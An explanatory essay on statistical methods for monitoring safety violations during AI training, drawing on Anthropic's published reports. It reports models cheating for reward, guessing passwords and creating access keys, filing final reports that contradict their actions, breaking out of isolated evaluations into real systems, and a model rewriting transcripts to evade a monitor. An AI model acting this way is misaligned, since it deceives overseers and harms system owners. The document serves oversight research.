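# Monitoring safety violations during AI training: sequential statistics and smoothed curves

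## Safety violations as a stream of data from a training run

Monitoring safety violations during training means counting how often an AI model breaks a stated rule and judging from the counts whether something has gone wrong. The rule may be a speed limit for a simulated robot, or a ban on using passwords that nobody gave the model. The counts come in batch by batch. Several bad batches in a row may be due to chance, but waiting to find out takes time. Doctors who run clinical trials and engineers who inspect factory output face the same problem.

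### Steps, episodes and a moving policy

The violations discussed here arise in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical score (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored well. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. The model's policy at a given moment, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the probability that it takes action $y$ in situation $x$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explaining these terms to statisticians, treats a language model's prompt as the situation and its response as the action.

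A training run is the whole process of training one model, and it consists of steps. At each step, the training software draws a batch of tasks, the current policy attempts them, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the software updates the model's parameters. A step here means one update, though researchers who work with simulated robots also use the word for a single moment within an episode. Each update changes the policy slightly, so the episodes at different steps come from slightly different policies.

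Language-model trainers commonly have the policy attempt each task several times within a step. The reason lies in how methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) turn rewards into updates. As set out in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), GRPO gives attempt $k$ at a task an "advantage", its reward relative to the other attempts at the same task:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

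where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose ten attempts include two successes, worth 1 each, and eight failures, worth 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each success has an advantage of about +2 and each failure about −0.5. The update makes the successful responses more likely and the failures less so. Now suppose that one of the two successes came from copying the answer out of a file the model should not have opened. A checker that looks only at the answer scores it like the honest success, and the update makes the copying more likely next time. This is one way in which a violation rate can climb during a run without anybody having changed anything.

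The rate can also move because the tasks change. When all ten attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. *Composition-RL* (2026) covers a common remedy, dynamic sampling, in which the software draws more tasks than it needs and discards the uninformative ones. As the model improves, harder tasks replace easy ones in the batch. If the model cheats more often on hard tasks, the overall rate rises even though it cheats no more often on any single task than before.

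A violation rate therefore depends on both the policy and the set of tasks. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses a success rate with two indices, one for the training iteration and one for the prompt, and the same notation works for violations. If $p_{t,\tau}$ is the probability that the policy at step $t$ commits a violation on task $\tau$, the violation rate $p_t$ is the average of $p_{t,\tau}$ over the tasks in use at that step. Developers see a count of bad episodes, and sometimes a plot of those counts, but not $p_t$ itself. For example, *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) includes curves that show the rate of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring) at each step, without averaging over time.

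### Costs with a limit, and episodes with a flag

A violation is an episode, or an action within it, that breaks a stated safety rule or cost limit. Researchers in two traditions interpret this definition differently.

In robotics and control, researchers write the rule as a numerical cost. Their standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of passing from one state to the next, and a reward for each action. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a limit $d$. In its simplest form, the one in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the aim is to find the policy that solves

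$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at moment $t$ of an episode and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the episodes that policy $\pi$ might produce. Many versions also discount later moments so that they weigh less. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of benchmark tasks for simulated robots, attach costs to collisions, to exceeding a speed limit and to letting a forbidden limb touch the ground. They call a policy safe when its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25.

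The constraint applies to the average cost per episode. A policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 2,000 in the hundredth averages 20, which is within a limit of 25. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as statistical because it bounds the expected cost over many episodes but does not rule out individual violations. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same gap by also checking each action against a threshold that depends on how much of the budget remains.

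Researchers disagree about whether the limit should ever be above zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for zero in safety-critical settings, on the ground that a positive limit confuses the statement of the problem with a tuning parameter of the algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues think the answer depends on the use, since perfect safety may be unattainable for a car among unpredictable pedestrians, whereas a nuclear reactor allows no margin for error. The choice affects monitoring because, with a limit of zero, one confirmed violation is enough to show that the limit has been exceeded, and statistics add little. If the limit is 1%, the developer needs a rule for deciding how many violations are too many, since a single one doesn't show that the rate is above the limit.

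With language models, even recognising a violation is difficult. A physics simulator stores the position of every wall, so it can compute a collision exactly. There is no comparable record of whether a coding agent cheated on a test, so a detector has to judge the transcript. The detector may be a program, a person or, commonly, another language model, and it flags each episode that it judges to be a violation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes classifiers that flag training episodes for cheating that earned reward, for final reports that contradict what the model did, and for using or searching for credentials the model should not have. For cheating, the company sampled episodes at every training step.

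A flag can be wrong. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that draws on eleven public datasets, measured how well off-the-shelf language models detect reward hacking. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the benchmark's main track, the models scored between 0.817 and 0.962. The four best models did worse on two of the datasets, which *RH-Detect* attributes to long transcripts of tool use, a kind that agent training produces in large numbers.

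The two traditions fit into one formula if the cost of an episode is 1 when it contains a violation and 0 when it does not. The expected cost is then the violation rate, and the limit $d$ is the highest rate the developer has decided in advance to tolerate.

### A running example

The example here is an invented training run of 1,000 steps. At each step, a detector screens 200 episodes, consisting of 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The limit on the violation rate is 1%. The true rate is exactly 1% through step 600 and 2% from step 601 onward. For now, the detector makes no mistakes.

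| | Steps 1–600 | Steps 601–1,000 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 1% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Episodes screened | 120,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected violations per step | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Expected violations in total | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,800 |
| Expected total at the limit | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |

To keep the arithmetic readable, these rates are higher than the ones Anthropic measured for its own model (about 0.06% for rewarded cheating in a large group of coding environments, 0.43% for credential misuse). A rate right on the limit can occur in practice, because some algorithms for constrained problems raise the penalty on cost while the cost is above the limit and relax it while the cost is below. They therefore tend to incur as much cost as the limit allows.

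Doubling the violation rate raises the expected count per step from two to four, and chance moves the count by as much. If the 200 episodes were independent, about 13% of the steps before the change would show no violations and about 5% would show five or more. After the change, nearly a quarter of the steps would show two or fewer. Real counts vary more widely, because ten attempts at one tempting task tend to produce violations together. Successive steps also resemble one another (autocorrelation).

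### Null hypothesis, p-value, false alarm, power

Statisticians handle such noise by first stating a null hypothesis, which describes what they would believe if nothing were wrong. Here, the null hypothesis is that the violation rate is at most 1%, and the alternative hypothesis is that it is higher. The p-value is the probability, computed under the null hypothesis, of data at least as extreme as those observed. *On p-Values and Statistical Significance* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) explains it with a comparison of two proportions. Suppose one step of the running example yields six violations. If the true rate is 1% and the 200 episodes are independent, the probability of six or more violations is 0.016, which is the p-value. Five violations would give 0.052.

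Before looking at the data, the tester also picks a threshold, $\alpha$, which *A logical analysis of null hypothesis significance testing using popular terminology* defines as the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. By convention it is often 0.05. The p-value for six violations is below that threshold, and the p-value for five is just above it. The same article warns against a common misreading of p-values, which here would be to treat 0.016 as the probability that the rate is within the limit. That probability would also depend on how plausible a breach was before anyone looked.

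A monitoring rule uses the test to decide when to raise an alarm, an announcement that the rate exceeds the limit or has changed. For example, a rule might raise an alarm at six or more violations in a step. A false alarm is one raised when the rate has neither exceeded the limit nor changed. It concerns the whole run, unlike a mistaken flag, which concerns one episode. A rule can raise false alarms even if the detector is perfect, because the number of violations varies by chance. Power is the probability that the rule raises an alarm when something really is wrong. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the six-or-more rule has a power of about 21% at any one step.

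The rule also fails in the other direction, by raising too many false alarms, when the developer applies it at every step. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, note that repeating a test as data accumulate makes at least one false rejection more likely than a single test would. With a 1.6% chance of a false alarm at each step, the developer should expect nine or ten over the first 600 steps, and the chance of having none is below one in ten thousand. Each check that could raise an alarm is called a look, and the design of the rule should account for the number of looks from the start.

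### Three questions about one stream

The question "Is the run safe?" is too vague to test. It covers at least three separate questions, and a method built for one can mislead when used for another.

Asking whether the rate is above the limit now means comparing the current policy's rate with a fixed number, regardless of the run's history. A run that has stayed at 1.5% since its first step is in breach even though its rate never rose. The current rate is hard to estimate because each policy in the running example produces only 200 screened episodes before an update replaces it, too few to tell 1% from 2% with any confidence. Adding episodes from earlier steps gives a steadier estimate, but of a mixture of policies, most of which have already been replaced.

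*Has the rate changed?* To answer this, a developer compares the run with its own past, not with the limit. A run whose violation rate rises from 0.2% to 0.8% is still within a limit of 1%, but the rate has quadrupled, and a developer may well want to know. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, presents the problem as a choice between the hypothesis that a change occurs at some time $\nu$ and the hypothesis that it never does ($\nu = \infty$). *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines a false alarm as a change declared before it occurs. Guarding against false alarms makes detection slower. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), one procedure detects a shift in the mean 60 observations after it occurs, and an attempt to detect it sooner produces a false alarm at observation 112.

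Greenberg and Mannor test a fixed agent that has finished training, using a reference set of up to 10,000 recorded episodes of normal behavior. In that setting, the null hypothesis can be that nothing has changed. Testing is harder during training because the policy changes at every step by design. The null hypothesis can then only be that the violation rate has stayed constant, and the only reference data come from earlier in the same run.

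*How much has accumulated?* This is the total number of violations across all the policies the run has passed through. If the detector screens every episode and makes no mistakes, the developer can add up the violations without a statistical test. The total is uncertain if the developer screens only a sample of episodes or the detector makes mistakes. How much the total matters depends on where the violations happen. *SB-TRPO* does not count them because it assumes that training happens in simulation or another setting that contains the damage. That assumption fails if the agent trains with access to working credentials or live systems.

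The total number of violations is little help in judging the final policy. The running example produces 2,800 expected violations and ends with a policy whose violation rate is twice the limit. A run with a violation rate of 5% for its first 200 steps and 0.5% for the remaining 800 has the same expected total, but its final policy is at half the limit.

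## How AI developers monitor and report violations during training

AI developers can look for violations before training by checking the tasks, during training by screening episodes, and after training by searching stored transcripts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described all three checks in documents it published between April and September 2026.

The checks focus on training environments. An environment consists of a task, the setting in which the model attempts it (often a simulated computer), and the code that scores the attempt. A scoring program that accepts a faked result, or a task that nobody could solve honestly, rewards the model for cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated tests afterwards, the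 model tended to break out of the closed-off computer it was meant to stay on, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before that training and the public Claude models all behaved far better in the same simulations. Cheating during training can therefore matter even if nobody outside the company sees the episodes.

### Checking the tasks and screening the episodes

Anthropic reviews training environments before a run starts. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview, describes a search for reward hacks and for prompts that ask for one thing while the scoring rewards another. The company found and fixed numerous faults. It had not measured the search's effectiveness, and it knew that the model had trained on some problematic environments that the search missed. A separate check looked for environments in which gathering resources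 or influence would help a model score well. No environment rated high on that measure, and staff who read the highest-rated ones found nothing worrying.

By the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic, its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software around them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. This share of environments can't be read as a violation rate, because one faulty environment may produce a violation in every episode and another in almost none.

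Automated detectors screen episodes during a training run. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a test of this screening, and three days later it corrected the report to clarify that the test had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Staff ran the component on a set of realistic reward hacks and on datasets from earlier research into emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly more widely. The component reliably detected all of the emergent misalignment datasets and about 90% of the reward hacks.

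The 90% is the share of kinds of reward hack that the component detected, not the share of bad episodes it caught. Anthropic counted a hack as detected if the component flagged it often enough for the company to rate it a severe issue, had it turned up in training. A kind of hack can therefore pass the test even if the component misses many instances of it. Suppose a hack appears in 6% of episodes and the component catches one instance in three. It still flags 2% of all episodes, which could well be enough to prompt an investigation. If the same hack appeared in 0.06% of episodes, the component would flag one episode in 5,000, and the hack might never be rated severe. The test is better evidence about hacks that have become common than about rare ones.

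Anthropic also tried to defeat its own screening by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the component reliably detected, to make them harder to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60% but pushed none of the hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between edits, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because the model gets no such feedback in real training.

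Anthropic avoids training directly against its monitors on purpose. If the reward fell whenever a detector raised a flag, the model could learn to avoid flags instead of violations, and a falling count would be weak evidence that violations had fallen. When a monitor finds a problem, staff build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it, then write new training data that resembles neither the evaluation nor the monitor's findings. The monitors therefore influence training only through people's decisions. Anthropic followed the same principle in August 2026, when it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. For its security evaluations, it had built a detector that blocks attempts to break out of the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. It deployed a similar detector for training, modified so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

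### What people do with the flags

Anthropic reports that its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flagged environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag. How quickly a monitoring system reacts depends on its reviewers as well as its detector. A detector that flags a fault on the first day provides little protection if a reviewer dismisses the flag and nobody returns to it for a month.

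The clearest case of a developer reacting quickly came in February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview. Anthropic staff noticed that the model had started leaving notes for a reviewer in its replies and code comments, even when the prompt mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the behavior appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

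This is one of the few published cases that let outsiders estimate detection delay. The saved copy predated the behavior, so at most about three days of training passed between the behavior's first appearance and the decision to go back. Each further day before the discovery would have meant discarding another day of training. Anthropic does not say how often the notes appeared or what convinced staff to go back. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company did not detect the tendency to hack rewards until late in training, and it started building its monitoring tools then.

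### The rates Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1

The most complete figures are in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Most of the evaluations cover the finished model, but Anthropic also reviewed training by running automated classifiers over training episodes and comparing the results with those for every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.6.

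| Behavior flagged | Environments covered | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward | A large family of coding environments | about 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% |
| Attempts to cheat | Those shared with the most recent models | about 20% | up to about 28% |
| Final report contradicts what the model did | Those shared with the earliest models | 0.18% | 0.16% to 0.59% |
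| Credential misuse | A fixed set already in use for the earliest models | no flags | below 0.01% |
| Credential misuse | Full training mix | 0.43% | no comparison given |

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, was the detector for the two cheating measures. It looked for episodes in which the model in training tried to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, then judged whether the attempt had earned reward. Attempts appeared in about one in five episodes, and attempts that earned reward appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. These figures come from different sets of environments, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a success rate. Anthropic declines to compare attempt rates between models trained on different environments, because whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context.

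Before setting a limit, a developer would have to choose between these definitions. Rewarded cheating endangers training more directly because the updates reinforce it. Attempts are so common that a run would exceed a 1% limit on them at every step.

The classifier for false reports flags only clear-cut cases. This gives it high precision, meaning that most of its flags are right, but it misses doubtful cases. The 0.18% is therefore better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of how often the model misreported its work. Rates can still be compared between models if the classifier misses about the same share of false reports for each. Later models have lower rates, between 0.16% and 0.30%, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

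The measured rate of credential misuse depends on which environments are monitored. In the old, fixed set of environments, the classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 for it. Across the full mix, which includes newer environments that earlier models never trained in, it flagged 0.43% of episodes, including attempts and cases in which the model gave up or corrected itself. A developer who monitored only the old set, to keep comparisons between models consistent, would have concluded that the problem had disappeared.

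The measure of cheating covers the whole run because its episodes came from every training step. Anthropic reports that the rates were "roughly stable throughout", but the chart has one bar per model and no time axis, so readers can't tell how large a rise would still have counted as roughly stable.

The error bars are labelled as 95% confidence intervals, but Anthropic does not state how it calculated them. The method matters at rates this low. Suppose 100,000 screened episodes yield 60 flags, a rate of 0.06%. If the episodes are independent, the interval runs from about 0.045% to 0.075%, well below the next-best model's 0.12%. If the flags come in clumps, as violations on a tempting task tend to, the correct interval is wider, by an amount that depends on the size of the clumps. Anthropic does not state how many episodes it screened or whether it allowed for clumping. The gap between 0.06%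 and 0.12% is probably too large for clumping to reverse the ranking, but clumping could explain a rise from 0.06% to 0.08% within one run.

### A curve with six points

Grader awareness is the only measure in the training review that comes with a curve over time. It means that the model mentions a grader or a reward in its output although nothing in the prompt indicates that one exists. This is not a violation in itself, and Anthropic does not think the model was gaming its grader in most of the flagged cases. The company watches for it because a model that is thinking about its grader may start trying to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task.

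The detector, again Opus 4.8, labeled each transcript as showing grader awareness or not. Anthropic then split the episodes into four groups, by whether the task was agentic coding (multi-step coding with tools) and whether the episode was longer or shorter than the median for its kind of task. It did this because grader awareness is much more common in long episodes, and episode length shifted during the run. With this changing mix, a single overall curve would have moved even if the model's behavior had stayed the same. Within each group the rate stayed fairly constant. Most long coding episodes already showed grader awareness when reinforcement learning began. In environments meant to train the model's values, where Anthropic considers the behavior more worrying, the rate was around 5% at the end of training.

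Each point on the curves pools a sixth of the run, so a rise that began and ended within one sixth would hardly show. Six points may be enough to answer Anthropic's question, which was whether awareness had drifted upwards from the beginning of the run to the end. But nobody could use them to decide during the run whether to intervene, because the first point is complete only after a sixth of training.

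### Credential guessing

During the Mythos 5.1 run, the company trained the model to operate ordinary graphical software. Relatively early in the run, people reading transcripts first noticed that some of the training environments for this were rewarding destructive actions. A small fraction of the tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password. Getting past the screen earned reward, so the model learned to guess common passwords and, in more extreme cases, to create new access keys for itself.

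Anthropic then built an evaluation from simulated computers that had not shown the problem in training. When given a login screen and no password, every production Claude model tried to guess the password in 100% of attempts. Mythos 5.1 also used what Anthropic calls more egregious hacks in around 20% of attempts. A wider audit later found that around half of the company's computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or left an obvious opening for it. Anthropic removed those environments from future runs until it could improve them, and added new ones designed to discourage hacking.

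The company says its earlier checks failed because it had tested the environments with older, weaker models that could not find the hacks, and because it had not rechecked the older environments after improving its methods. Automated screening was also difficult, because a simulated desktop allows so many ways of doing things that a classifier often can't tell whether an unusual one is cheating.

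The 100% rate in the evaluation covers only episodes in which the model met an access barrier, while the 0.43% rate in training covers all episodes, most of which had no such barrier. If 0.4% of tasks presented a login screen and the model guessed credentials every time, the overall violation rate would stay at 0.4% for the entire run. Anthropic's figures do not show that this explains the 0.43%, which comes from a classifier with its own definition of misuse. A low, steady rate may mean that the model seldom breaks the rule or that it seldom has the chance, so a developer has to count opportunities as well as violations to tell which.

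A rule that detects change would also have helped little if the guessing had been present from the first step, as it may have been for a model whose predecessors had guessed too. A comparison with a fixed limit could have caught it if the developer had set a limit specifically for those environments and had a detector that could identify the behavior.

### Searching the stored transcripts

The third kind of check happens after the fact. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gotten into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts in its own records. The search found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized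 access to real computer systems.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August among transcripts the search had overlooked, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger scan that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from reinforcement learning environments. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

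All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations, not in training. One outside partner had built the evaluations. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The result is partly reassuring about training, because the scan found no case of a model attacking outside systems from a training environment on the scale of those four. This result doesn't cover the violations in the table above. A model that copies an answer from a forbidden file on a sealed computer leaves no sign of internet access, so the first stage would have no basis for passing the transcript on. The second stage relied on a language model's judgment, which has failed on this kind of material. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the known incidents, those that read the model's written reasoning missed the most serious one, because the reasoning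 led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

The investigators also searched training transcripts for what they call biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. They found instances, but the rate did not increase over training, and they took this to suggest that the environments do not directly reward such reasoning. The lack of an increase does not show whether the initial rate was acceptable.

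A search of this kind can cover far more than any live review, but it finds incidents late. About seven months passed between the January incident and its discovery, and another company's announcement prompted the search that eventually led to it.

### Limits, alarm rules and looks

To work out how often a monitoring rule raises false alarms, an outsider needs to know the limit, the rule for raising an alarm, and how often the developer checks the data. Anthropic's three main public accounts of its training monitoring contain little of this information.

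| Source | Limit | Alarm rule | Schedule of looks | Method for error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, risk update, April 2026 | none | a frequency above which an issue counts as severe; value not given | none | no error bars |
| Anthropic, post on security efforts, August 2026 | none | none | none | no error bars |
| Anthropic, training review in the system card, September 2026 | none | none | episodes sampled at every step, but no times for judging them | "95% CI", no method |

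The severity threshold in the April document is the closest thing to an alarm rule. It shows that Anthropic compares the frequency of flags with a fixed standard. Outsiders cannot calculate how often a harmless run would cross the threshold without knowing its value and the number of episodes over which Anthropic computes the frequency. Anthropic redacted parts of the document to protect its intellectual property, and it may use unpublished thresholds internally.

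Developers may sample episodes at every training step but check the results much less often, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. If staff collect episodes continuously but judge them once a week, they make only a handful of checks in a run of several weeks. A program that compares the violation count with a threshold after each update may make thousands.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months. In October 2026 it added standalone reports, including *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers testing and internal use but not training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on monitoring during training and evaluations. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, has a section on reward hacking during training.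 The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists that section among the topics of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Developers sometimes disclose their own mistakes in training as well as the model's. In the April risk update, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let the scoring code see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its thinking. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August Risk Report discloses more such errors, including an instance of training directly on misaligned behavior in a production run. He was reassured on balance that the company had volunteered so much. He was less convinced by its claim that monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model, because it had overlooked the July incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

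Outside scrutiny of these reports has been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But people who see only a report can't recompute a violation rate from the episodes. METR expects different terms in future, now that some developers have begun to give outside evaluators access to their offices and systems.

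### Other developers and the law

OpenAI's July disclosure and Anthropic's four incidents concerned evaluations, although Mowshowitz says the failures leading up to OpenAI's disclosure also corrupted part of the company's training pipeline. Google has published figures from a training run that accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning. Outsiders can learn about particular events from disclosures like these, but not how often a developer checks its runs or what would lead it to stop one.

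California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act both require developers to report incidents, but they define an incident mainly by the harm it does. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both.

The California act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovering it. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This could happen during training, and the developer would then have to report it. A rewarded-cheating rate of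 0.06%, or even 6%, would not by itself require a report.

The European code, also from 2025, is voluntary. Developers who sign it agree to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches. They also agree to evaluate a model at trigger points they define beforehand, for example by elapsed time, amount of training computation or stage of development. These trigger points are closer to a schedule of looks than anything in the California act. However, each evaluation tests the model as it is at that point, and the code does not require developers to count violations in the training episodes between evaluations or to publish a violation rate.

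## What smoothed and correlated curves show and hide

A violation rate varies so much by chance from one step to the next that researchers often plot a smoothed curve. Smoothing removes much of the noise, but it also delays changes in the curve, flattens short bursts and makes neighbouring points look alike. Episodes in a training run resemble one another even without smoothing, so 200 of them may carry no more information than 50 independent ones.

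### The exponential moving average

A common way to smooth a training curve is the exponential moving average:

$$s_t = b\,s_{t-1} + (1-b)\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the share of violations at step $t$, $s_t$ is the smoothed value, and $b$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old smoothed value carries over to each step. The value from $k$ steps ago has weight $(1-b)b^k$, so the weight of old data shrinks gradually but never reaches zero. With $b = 0.99$, the newest step has a weight of 1%, and a step 100 steps back has 0.37%.

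If the raw values are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the smoothed value is the sum of the squared weights times $\sigma^2$:

$$\text{Var}(s_t) = \sigma^2 (1-b)^2 \left(1 + b^2 + b^4 + \dots\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-b}{1+b}$$

For $b = 0.99$ the factor is 1/199, so the smoothed value is as steady as a plain average of 199 steps. The training curves in *HackAtari* (2024), a set of modified Atari games for testing learning agents, use $1-b = 2/(1+50)$, with an "effective window size" of 50. The name fits because the formula then gives a variance factor of exactly 1/50, the same as for a plain average of 50 steps.

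In the running example, the standard deviation of the raw share at a 1% rate is 0.70 percentage points if the 200 episodes are independent. Smoothing with $b = 0.99$ reduces it to 0.05 points.

The smoothed points are strongly correlated even if the raw data are not. The value $k$ steps later equals $b^k s_t$ plus a contribution from new data, so its correlation with $s_t$ is $b^k$. With $b = 0.99$, the correlation is 0.90 for points ten steps apart and 0.37 for points a hundred steps apart. Independent data cross their average about every second step, but this smoothed curve crosses its average only about once in 22 steps. It therefore drifts up and down in long waves that look like trends, even though the underlying rate is constant.

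The starting value also affects the average for a while. If the software starts the average at zero, a true rate of 1% appears as 0.5% after 69 steps. Starting from the first observation avoids that bias, but that single noisy observation still has half of the total weight after 69 steps.

### Bursts, shifts and thresholds

Suppose that 20% of the episodes at one step contain violations, 40 out of 200 where two would be normal. Nobody could mistake the raw count for chance. The smoothed curve with $b = 0.99$ moves from 1% to

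$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 20\% = 1.19\%$$

Twenty consecutive steps at a rate of 2% would raise the smoothed curve to 1.18%. A reader of the curve therefore can't easily tell one very bad batch from a run of slightly bad ones, although they would need different investigations.

A smoothed curve is slow to show a lasting shift. When the true rate in the running example doubles after step 600, the expected height of the curve $k$ steps later is $2\% - 0.99^k \times 1\%$. The expected curve takes 69 steps, or 13,800 episodes, to get halfway to 2%, and 230 steps to reach 1.9%. A developer who waits for the curve to get that close to 2% will have used more than half of the 400 steps that remained after the shift.

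The threshold causes much of this delay. The smoothed value has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, so a limit three standard deviations above 1% would be 1.15%. The expected curve passes that level 17 steps after the shift. The burst to 1.19% would also cross it, though it would be barely visible on a chart whose axis runs from 0% to 5%. Smoothing is sound when the analyst calculates the limits for the smoothed statistic, as engineers do for control charts of smoothed data. On a curve without limits, the threshold depends on the reader's judgment and the scale of the axis.

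Smoothing also has a good record where the underlying level moves slowly and a short delay does little harm. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied predictions that developers use to choose between language models, such as which of two partly trained models will score better at the end of training. At almost every training step, a moving average of the benchmark scores predicted the final order better than the latest score did. When they used small models to predict the ranking of large ones, averaging the scores of each model's last few checkpoints raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks. On one of the benchmarks, one model's scores varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints, so a single checkpoint could easily mislead.

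A researcher can also smooth a plotted curve without affecting the reported number. *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* (2026) plots exponential moving averages but takes its score from a separate, unweighted average over 100 episodes, so the score doesn't depend on $b$. However, the paper reports the highest such average a run reached, and the highest of many noisy averages tends to lie above the true level. Similarly, a developer who reported the lowest violation rate in any stretch of a run would tend to understate the model's true rate.

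### Pooling steps into blocks

Another way to smooth a curve is to pool the violations in each block of steps and plot one rate per block. With blocks of 100 steps, each rate is based on 20,000 episodes and has a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points if the episodes are independent. Because the blocks do not overlap, pooling creates no autocorrelation of its own. But it hides bursts as much as the moving average does. One step at 20% among 99 normal steps raises the plotted rate to 1.19% with either method.

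Longer blocks also delay when the curve shows a change. If a developer splits the running example into six blocks, as Anthropic did for its curve of grader awareness in Mythos 5.1, the shift falls inside the fourth block, which covers steps 501 to 667. That block averages 1.4%, from 100 steps at 1% and 67 steps at 2%. This is far outside chance variation, so a developer with a stated threshold could act at step 667. But the developer can't tell from that point whether the rate rose to 2% partway through the block or to 1.4% at the beginning. The first point at the full 2% comes only at step 833, when the fifth block ends.

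An average over everything since the first step reacts even more slowly because it weights old data as heavily as new data. In the running example, it is 1.14% a hundred steps after the shift and 1.4% when the run ends.

### Averaging over several runs

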